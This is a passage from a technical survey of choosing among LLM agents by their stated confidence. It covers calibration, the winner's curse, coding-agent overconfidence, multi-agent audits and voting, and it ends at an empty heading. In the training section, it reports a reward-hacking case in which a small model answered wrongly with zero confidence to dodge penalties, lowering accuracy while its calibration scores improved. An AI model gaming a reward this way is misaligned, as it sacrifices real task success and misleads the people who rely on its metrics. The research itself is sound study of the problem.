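If each agent has its own map from reported score to success rate, X's 0.95 becomes 0.9, its 0.85 becomes 0.5, and Y's 0.80 becomes 0.7. The orchestrator then picks X when X reports 0.95 and Y otherwise, and is right (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of the time. Neither agent has improved at its work or at judging its own answers.

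Subtracting the offsets would have been enough here. X's average report is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its offset is 0.20, while Y's is 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.75 and 0.65 for X and 0.70 for Y, which lead to the same choices as the full maps. But if Y were right 80% of the time, it would have no offset, and its score of 0.80 would beat both of X's corrected scores. Selection would then be right 80% of the time. Full maps would still pick X when it reports 0.95, and would be right 85% of the time. Subtracting an offset lowers both of X's scores equally, so it can't correct for the fact that X's reports differ by less than its success rates do.

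*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports a real case of offset. Typical token probabilities vary so much between models that particular models systematically dominate comparisons of raw scores. The paper rescales each model's scores using that model's own average and spread before comparing them.

Separate maps would change nothing for agents A and B, whose scores already match their success rates. Only a rule that uses both scores together could find the better choices. Separate maps also can't help if the agents' scores don't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. An agent that is right equally often at every score it reports gets a flat map, which turns all its scores into its overall accuracy. If this is true of all the agents, the orchestrator always picks the one with the highest overall accuracy, so it doesn't need to ask for confidence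 scores.

Always picking the best agent can still be a big improvement on choosing by raw confidence scores. In Lee's test, with good calibration maps, nearly every question would have gone to Claude Fable 5 instead of DeepSeek V4.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even if no agent overstates its confidence on average, the agent that reports the highest confidence in a comparison has usually overstated it. Suppose five equally able agents each have a 0.6 chance of success, and each reports 0.6 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest report averages about 0.72, although the agent that made it still succeeds 60% of the time.

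Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value turns out worse than estimated on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. The paper's simplest example has three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of one. The table shows what happens as the true values move apart, using figures from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error.

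| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overstatement by the winner, in the same units | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The second row describes agents with true chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent with the highest score overstates its chance by about 0.05 on average, and it is the best agent 73% of the time.

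When all the agents are equally good, the inflated score doesn't make the choice worse, but it does distort any later step that uses the score, such as a threshold for detecting requests outside the assistant's scope. If each of ten agents has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding the threshold on an out-of-scope question, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A threshold that suits a small pool may therefore be too low for a large one.

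Choosing the highest score can pick a worse agent when some agents' scores are noisier than others, even if no agent has an offset, as here. Suppose a sixth agent joins the five above. Its true chance of being right is 0.65, and it always reports exactly that. It is chosen only if all five of the others report less than 0.65. Each does so with probability 0.69, so the best agent is chosen only 0.69⁵, or about 16%, of the time. The chosen agent is right about 61% of the time, whereas always using the sixth agent would give 65%.

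This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the five noisy agents are not calibrated at each score. Each is right 60% of the time whether it reports 0.5 or 0.72, so a calibrated version would always report 0.6 and the sixth agent would win every time. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that works in this direction. It pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further.

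*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how much of the winner's lead is real. It deals with systems that generate several candidate changes and keep the one that measures best, but the formula applies to agents too. Leaving out errors that all the candidates share, it is

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per agent. Suppose that five agents' true chances vary independently from task to task around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that their errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ is 0.112, h² is 0.2 and κ is 1.16. The winner reports 0.73 on average, but its true chance averages 0.626. Choosing by score therefore raises the average true chance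 by 2.6 percentage points, compared with the 13 points one would expect from the scores.

Correcting the winning score doesn't necessarily improve the choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that adjusting the top score on a leaderboard of language models reduces its inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank. Overall calibration doesn't prevent inflation either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a case study of matching refugees to places, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin argue that a model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated and still overestimate the results of the choices it recommends. In the small example of agents A and B, the winning report averages 0.65, but selection is right half the time.

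### Comparing agents on the same task

Highest-score selection only ever compares scores on one task, so a measure of its usefulness should do the same. Pairwise resolution takes every pair of agents that attempted the same task with one right and one wrong, and asks how often the right one was more confident. Ties count as half:

R = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

The closest published measure is within-question discrimination, from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025). It compares one model's repeated answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. Armstrong compares answers from different models, so the models' offsets also affect the result. He treats this as separate from whether models with higher average confidence are more accurate, because the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

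With two agents, pairwise resolution leads directly to accuracy. Selection is right whenever both agents are right, and in a share R of the cases where exactly one is, if the orchestrator breaks ties at random:

accuracy of selection = P(both right) + P(exactly one right) × R

Suppose two agents are both right on the same 50% of tasks, and exactly one is right on another 30%. If the better agent is right in two thirds of those cases, it scores 50% + 20% = 70% alone. With a pairwise resolution of 0.6, the right agent reports the higher score in 60% of those cases, so choosing the highest score gives 50% + 18% = 68%. This is better than a coin toss, which would give 65%, but worse than always using the better agent. Choosing the highest score does better than that only if pairwise resolution exceeds the better agent's share of the cases where exactly one agent is right, here 0.67. In a larger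 pool, a right agent has to outscore every wrong one, so pairwise resolution alone no longer determines accuracy.

Offsets affect pairwise resolution but not an agent's own AUROC. If X's and Y's successes are independent given X's score, the separate maps raise R from 0.5 to about 0.74.

Pooled AUROC, which mixes the answers from all tasks, can be much higher than pairwise resolution. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Comparing the ten right answers with the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 1, and 18 are ties, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9. Within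 each question, all the scores are the same, so AUROC is 0.5. The scores show which question is easier but don't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

One way to see why is to split a score into parts:

score = average + task effect + agent effect + remainder

The task effect raises or lowers all the agents' scores together, so it cancels when the orchestrator compares them. The agent effect favours the same agent on every task. Only the remainder can show that a particular agent suits a particular task. An informative task effect raises pooled AUROC even though it can't affect which agent is chosen. An individual agent's AUROC has the same weakness, because an agent can separate its right answers from its wrong ones just by recognising hard tasks, which may be hard for the other agents too.

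Experiments suggest that much of the signal in confidence scores reflects how difficult a question is for the model. Zhou and colleagues scored answers from five reasoning models to mathematics and science questions, using four measures based on token probabilities. For every model and measure, the scores were better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. On the second task, all four measures were close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B. Information about difficulty appeared early in an answer, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

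Taubenfeld and colleagues found that choosing a scoring method by its calibration can select a worse method. They compared four ways of scoring repeated answers from nine models and used the scores as weights in a vote. Asking the model for a 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE, 0.005 after rescaling, but also the lowest within-question discrimination, 52.2%. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct gave a higher ECE, 0.030, but the best discrimination, 62.3%. With ten answers per question, the vote weighted by 0-or-1 scores matched an unweighted vote with 11.1 answers, while the vote weighted by probabilities matched one with 18.6.

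A trained router can also have a higher pooled AUROC without choosing better agents. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, a trained router had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, against 0.721 for stated confidence. It chose no better because its most informative input was the discussion round, which is the same for every agent at a given decision.

Ties weaken pairwise resolution further. If a share t of the pairs are tied and the right agent wins a share w of the others, then

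R = (1 − t) × w + t / 2

With no ties, a w of 0.75 gives an R of 0.75. With ties in 40% of pairs, it gives 0.65.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well a language model's scores identify the best of several responses. The model, GPT-5, scored other models' responses rather than reporting its own confidence, but choosing the highest score poses the same problem in both cases. It used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 5,000 prompts with four responses each, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About two thirds of the pairs of responses were tied. GPT-5 gave the better response a higher score in 67.6% of the pairs without a tie, but its accuracy across all pairs was only 55.2% when each tie counted as half correct. Choosing the response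 with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Asking the judge directly which response was better recovered some of the missing information. When Landesberg did this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge had captured 21.1% of the possible gain before and captured 61.2% with direct comparison, although 500 pairs with a deliberately bad response inflated both figures. Agents that score only their own answers can't make this comparison because they don't see other agents' answers.

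Ties are also common among self-reports, as one would expect from models that use only a few values. In the Argonne audit, where all three agents were copies of one model, 32.7% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer were tied. In one case the agents answered 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78. The system chose 27, the right answer, only because it breaks ties by choosing whichever agent comes first. Recalibration can create more ties, since a map that never reverses the order of an agent's scores may still merge several of them into one value. If one agent has a better record on tied cases, an orchestrator can do better than choosing at random by picking that agent when scores tie.

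## How well agents' self-reports track their success

Most studies of self-reported confidence test one agent at a time. They measure each agent's offset and discrimination, but they can't show directly whether an orchestrator would choose well between agents, because that depends on how different agents' scores compare on the same task.

### Questions with one right answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given a suitable prompt format. In studies of verbalized confidence from 2023 and 2024, models often stated high confidence, but their ratings only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. One of these studies, by Xiong and colleagues, found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated, though, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

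ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about arithmetic or physical scenes, while others asked for the exact wording of a book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so even the direction of the error differs between models.

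Better calibration in stronger models doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that lower ECE may largely reflect higher accuracy. If a model always states 0.95 confidence and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05, but its AUROC stays at 0.5.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination separately, using 1,500 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The AUROC of 33 models ranged from 0.498 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649, while two open-weight OpenAI models reached about 0.80. The average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional questions and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Individual models' profiles across subjects were too unstable to rely on, partly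 because accurate models make few mistakes in any one subject.

The form of the question also mattered. Twenty of the models had taken another test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model separated its right answers from its wrong ones on that test did not correlate with how well its stated confidence separated them on MMLU.

Cacioli compared successive models and found that AUROC improved for different reasons. It rose from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Claude Opus 4.5, and the newer model was less confident on the mistakes that remained. It rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model corrected most of the older model's confident mistakes. On questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%.

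Anyone building an orchestrator could repeat an error from the study's first version, in which the program that read the models' replies recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one. This happened in 980 of 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B and gave the model an AUROC of 0.530. Without the invented values, its AUROC was 0.800.

Some smaller commercial models' self-reported confidence is a poor guide to which of their answers are correct, even in mathematics. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), AUROC averaged over three sets of problems was 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A medical pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, but the model made only about six mistakes in 108 trials, so this estimate is very uncertain.

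### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Agents that carry out long tasks have more ways to fail than models that answer a single question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied three coding agents on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task required changing 107 lines across about four files.

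For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success, so the estimates are a model's judgements of another copy's work. Before the work began, the second agent saw the task description and could read the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and could explore the changed code, but it did not see the test results. In a variant of this last stage, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

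| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
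| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Gemini succeeded least often but had the highest average estimate of its own success before and after the tasks. An orchestrator that compared the agents' estimates from before the tasks would have sent Gemini nearly all of them.

The AUROCs are low, and with only 100 tasks they are also imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they could see much more afterwards. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the model more confident. In one task, which involved a browser's dark mode, the model first estimated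 a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the name of a setting in the browser engine. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Agents' estimates usually fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's average estimate dropped to 17% by the last checkpoint, below its actual success rate, but the average for finished patches was 61%. An orchestrator comparing a Claude agent three quarters of the way through a task with one that had just finished would see a large difference in confidence that had little to do with either agent's chance of success.

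Agreement between models was no more reliable as a predictor of success. Before attempting the tasks, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but their shared prediction was right in only 13% of those cases.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates, which improved calibration for all three models. It also more than doubled the cost of an estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, although the differences could be due to chance. For GPT, the estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, which is close to subtracting a constant.

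Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact gaps may not apply to current agents. But the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, in which Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

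### Why recalibration adds no discrimination

For GPT, a simple statistical correction improved calibration far more than the search for bugs did. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates made after the work. This method turns a stated confidence c into

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + b))

and chooses a and b to fit known outcomes. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The paper mentions no separate tasks for testing the fitted curve, so the 0.01 may be flattering. But a large improvement is easy to get when nearly all the error is a constant excess of confidence.

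As long as a is positive, the curve keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58.

An invented example shows how little signal that leaves. Suppose an agent states 0.9 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 21, and states 0.6 on another 50 and succeeds on 14. It resembles GPT here, with a success rate of 35%, an average confidence of 0.75, an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.58. A perfect calibration map would change its 0.9 to 0.42 and its 0.6 to 0.28. That would reduce the ECE to zero, but the scores would still only separate tasks with a 42% chance of success from tasks with a 28% chance. If the orchestrator also had an agent with a 35% chance of success on every task, choosing between the two by corrected score would raise success from 35% to 38.5%.

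### Harder problems and longer tasks

An agent can be severely overconfident and still give estimates that help predict which tasks it will complete. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Its estimates still helped distinguish the conjectures it settled from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

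Part of the gap probably arises because the model kept only problems with high estimates, which favours overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. The AUROC is based on nine successes, some on related problems, and has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Ranking problems by these estimates can help a cascade, and the Khan Academy comparison is a more favourable case for that use.

In long tasks, the offset can change as the agent works. Lin and colleagues had agents state at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. On 300 questions that required looking up several facts, Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. A single recalibration map fitted to all the steps lowered its ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step and had an ECE of 0.248,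 but it answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), so the bias would have favoured the better agent in this pair.

Lin and colleagues found larger swings in calibration in a simulated household, where agents had up to 50 steps to find and move objects. Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 points overconfident to 83. When both models rated single steps rather than the whole task, they were underconfident throughout. An orchestrator that compared one agent's confidence in its next step with another's confidence in the whole task would be mixing errors in opposite directions.

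Llama's confidence predicted success on the whole task with an AUROC of 0.293, well below chance, so it tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. Lin and colleagues recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. Because success tended to fall as confidence rose, the fitted curve was almost flat, at the average success rate. ECE fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but AUROC rose only to 0.498. Reversing the order of the scores would have given an AUROC of about 0.71, but predicting success from the number of steps taken so far, with no self-report, gave 0.768.

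Step counts can also make confidence scores look more informative than they are. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of interactive tasks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. In the same household simulation, multiplying the confidences from all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. But replacing every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94, because the product shrinks as a run gets longer and long runs usually fail.

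Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found the same weakness in a smaller model. Before special training, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was between 0.46 and 0.58 in three environments, while a predictor that used only step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86. An orchestrator can count steps itself, so self-reports are useful only if they add information beyond the step count.

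### Tools and a training remedy

Xuan and colleagues found that their small model grew more confident in wrong answers when it used web search and less confident in them when it used a code interpreter. They point out that a search nearly always returns something. The agent may therefore treat the existence of results as support for its answer.

The coding agent was still badly calibrated. On two sets of competition problems, it was right less than 20% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.69.

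The researchers then trained search agents to report better confidence. They began with a reward that an earlier method had used, where q is the stated confidence:

reward = correct − λ(q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ at 1, an answer given with zero confidence gets no reward, whether it is right or wrong. The agent can therefore avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. On one set of factual questions, this training cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 43.1% to 22.3%. Its confidence looked excellent by the usual measures, with ECE falling from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC rising from 0.600 to 0.941.

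To prevent this, Xuan and colleagues separated the rewards for right and wrong answers:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

Under the new reward, a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Accuracy on the same questions was 45.5%, with an ECE of 0.303 and an AUROC of 0.699. Temperature scaling, which only rescales confidence, gave an ECE of 0.500 and left AUROC at 0.600. Unlike rescaling, the new reward changed which answers received higher confidence.

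The improvement carried over to factual questions outside the training data, where ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. When Xuan and colleagues trained a coding agent with the same reward, its ECE on the competition problems also fell but stayed above 0.5. The experiments covered only models with three to seven billion parameters, so they don't measure the gain for larger agents.

### Why one discount does not fit a mixed pool

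Most of these agents are overconfident, but lowering every score by the same amount can't change which agent has the highest score, and it gives poor estimates for most of the pool. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured the gap between estimated and actual success for three models on the same command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success before starting, and 32 attempts per task gave its actual success rate. Adding each model's gap to its success rate gives its approximate average estimate.

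| Model | Easier benchmark: actual, estimated | Gap | Harder benchmark: actual, estimated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73%, 86% | 13 points | 62%, 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, 77% | 22 points | 32%, 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, 80% | 38 points | 22%, 63% | 41 points |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. It succeeds more often than the original but gives lower estimates of its own success, so an orchestrator that compared the two models' average estimates would choose the weaker one.

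On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Lowering both estimates by the same amount leaves them tied. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence on the easier benchmark gives 75% for GLM-5.2 and 50% for Qwen3.5-9B. This is enough to choose GLM-5.2, although 50% is still far too high for Qwen3.5-9B.

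Separate discounts work fairly well here because each model's gap hardly changes between the two benchmarks, but they may not transfer to other kinds of work. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by about 40 points before starting terminal tasks but underestimated it by 12 points early in the household tasks. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, applying the terminal discount to the household agent would have made its early estimates much worse. Claude models show a similar contrast. Opus 4.5 was 34 points overconfident about its finished patches, while Opus 4.6 was underconfident on multiple-choice questions and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident when matching exam answers to their writers.

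A discount therefore needs to be specific to the model, its tools, the kind of task and the point at which the orchestrator asks. Three models with two sets of tools and four kinds of task make 24 combinations, even if the orchestrator always asks at the same point. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, 25 runs with known outcomes were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of trials. At 25 runs per combination, the pool would need 600 runs. In the same experiment, adding more runs with known outcomes did not improve discrimination.

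## Selection by stated confidence compared with other ways of choosing

To test highest-score selection directly, researchers can give several agents the same question, choose the most confident agent's answer, and check which of the answers other rules would have chosen. Jiang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory ran this test on agents that discuss a problem before the group submits an answer.

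### The Argonne audit

The main test used three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Before each turn, each agent privately gave a candidate answer and a confidence score, and the most confident agent wrote the next public message. After four turns, the agents voted on whether to approve an answer. If the group submitted a wrong answer, an evaluator gave a hint and the discussion continued.

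Jiang and colleagues calculated how often each rule would have chosen a correct answer in the 9,653 polls where at least one agent gave a usable answer. Every rule chose from the same answers, so the results are directly comparable.

| Rule | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Random usable answer | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Most confident agent | 49.7% |
| Trained router | 49.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
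| Perfect selector | 54.9% |

The perfect selector picks a right answer whenever the poll contains one. The other rules produced similar results partly because only 1,184 polls contained both a right and a wrong answer. In nearly all the others, the usable answers were either all right or all wrong, so choosing between them made no difference to accuracy. The published figures imply that in the 1,184 polls, the most confident agent was right about 58% of the time and a randomly chosen agent about 52%.

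Confidence therefore helped a little, but much less than its AUROC of 0.721 across all answers might suggest. Within the mixed polls, the right answer had a higher confidence score than the wrong one in only 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

The trained router had an AUROC of 0.806 but chose no better, because it relied mainly on which discussion round an answer came from, and all three answers in a poll come from the same round. Answers in later rounds were more often wrong, presumably because the easier problems had already been solved.

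Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with three copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and with multiple-choice questions in biology.

| Model and subject | Random usable answer | Most confident agent | Perfect selector | AUROC | ECE before and after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 49.0% | 49.7% | 54.9% | 0.721 | 0.278, 0.008 |
| gpt-oss, biology | 56.9% | 53.2% | 62.2% | 0.637 | 0.167, 0.023 |
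| Gemma, biology | 45.5% | 39.9% | 60.9% | 0.537 | 0.438, 0.008 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 47.4% | 36.2% | 56.6% | 0.440 | 0.443, 0.001 |

Choosing the most confident agent was worse than choosing at random in three of the four settings. For Gemma in mathematics, the AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher scores than right ones. In biology, both models had an AUROC above 0.5, but choosing the most confident agent still did worse than random choice. A developer who checked only the AUROC would probably have judged gpt-oss suitable for routing biology questions.

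The paper gives no confidence intervals for the last three rows, and the smallest gap, for gpt-oss in biology, is the least certain. Random choice also had a slight advantage because it drew only on usable answers, while the most confident agent sometimes gave no usable answer. For gpt-oss in mathematics, this lowered the confidence rule's result by at most 0.4 percentage points. This advantage probably explains little of the 11-point gap for Gemma, since the program could read 98.4% of Gemma's polls.

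#### Recalibration and the spoken answer

In the main test, the agents' average confidence was 79% and their accuracy was 52%. Jiang and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve on half the problems and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. This reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.721 to 0.720. All three answers in a poll pass through the same curve, so recalibration can't change their order, except by creating ties.

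Gemma's scores in mathematics are an extreme case. After recalibration, their ECE was almost zero, but their AUROC was only 0.530. Most of the new scores were close to 49%, the agents' average accuracy, so they matched accuracy on average but were almost useless for choosing among agents.

Recalibration was more useful for setting a threshold. Of gpt-oss's mathematics answers, 75% had a raw score of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. After recalibration, only 14% scored that high, but 91% of them were right.

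An agent may also change its answer after being selected. In 20.4% of cases in the main test, the answer in the public message differed from the one in the poll. In the three-way tie described earlier, for example, the agent that won the turn with the right answer, 27, then wrote 24 in its message. The group returned to 27 in the next round.

Most of the changed answers (62.4%) matched nothing the agent could see in the discussion, so it had apparently solved the problem again. Of the changed answers, 17.4% went from wrong to right and 25.7% from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy across all messages by 1.7 percentage points. Speaking raised accuracy in the other three settings, including by 0.9 points for gpt-oss in biology and 12.2 points for Gemma in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the poll's rigid format may limit agents' performance, but they didn't test this.

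A language-model agent in a system like 3S could change its answer in the same way between preview and execute mode. The orchestrator should hold the agent to its preview answer only if that answer is usually better than the one it gives in execute mode.

#### How far the audit reaches

Each pool in the audit consisted of copies of one model, so the agents shared a confidence scale. The audit therefore tests whether confidence can identify the better answer when agents score themselves on the same scale. A mixed pool adds the problem of different scales. In Armstrong's pool of 18 models, the more confident of two models was the right one in only 42.4% of cases on one set of coding tasks. But different models disagree more often than copies do, so a good selection rule can improve results more in a mixed pool.

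Jiang and colleagues worked from recorded polls and didn't rerun the discussions with recalibrated scores or another selection rule. Their results therefore apply to the answer chosen at each turn, not the answer the group would finally have submitted. The full discussions solved 89.2% of the problems, against 78.8% for a single agent revising its own work, but they used 12.8 times as many tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of routing by confidence.

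### Counting votes

Majority voting needs no confidence scores, only answers that can match. It relies on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and when all five agree they are right 88% of the time. If four of them copy the first, they always agree and are right 60% of the time. An orchestrator that sees only five matching votes can't tell whether the agents answered independently or copied.

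In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents see each other's answers. They built the agents by combining four small open models with five prompt styles. The agents first answered questions independently, then under several patterns of communication. These included debates, in which each agent sees everyone's first answer and may revise its own, and chains, in which each agent sees the answers of those before it.

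| Pattern and questions | Right agents that became wrong | Wrong agents that became right | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, school mathematics | 5.9% | 54.7% | +5.9 points |
| Debate, common misconceptions | 25.6% | 11.1% | +3.2 points |
| Chain, school mathematics | 6.1% | 54.5% | +5.7 points |
| Chain, common misconceptions | 31.7% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |

In the last row, nearly a third of the agents that had been right on their own became wrong, yet average accuracy hardly changed. On these questions, the share of agents that voted for the winning answer was much higher than that answer's chance of being right.

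Communication also made agents more likely to succeed or fail together. Compared with independent answering, a chain raised the correlation between two agents' results by about 18 points on a scale of 100, and a debate raised it by about 12. Agents built on the same model had a correlation about 10 points higher, although sharing a model explained almost none of the overall variation. Sharing a prompt style added less than one point. Giving several copies of one model different instructions may therefore do little to make their votes independent.

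Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to correct for this. It estimates the chance that the majority's answer is right by comparing the agents' answers after communication with the answers they gave alone, and by using a record of which agents tended to be right or wrong together on similar training questions. The network's average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.728 for the share of the vote. Platt scaling of the vote share left its AUROC at 0.728, as expected.

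They then used this estimate to choose among five complete outputs for each question, one from each communication pattern. This gave 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed pattern. Choosing the output with the largest vote share or the highest token probability did no better than that fixed pattern. This comparison is also direct, because every rule chose from the same outputs. But the successful rule needed labelled training questions and information about which benchmark each question came from, and it required running all five patterns.

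Voting can fail in the same way when a judge takes part. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer 2,450 medical questions. A majority vote on their independent answers was right 41.1% of the time. Accuracy was 42.2% when the agents read each other's answers and revised their own before a judge chose, but this used more than twice as many tokens. When the right answer was present at first but less popular than a wrong one, this process still ended with that wrong answer 73% of the time.

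### Judges and controllers

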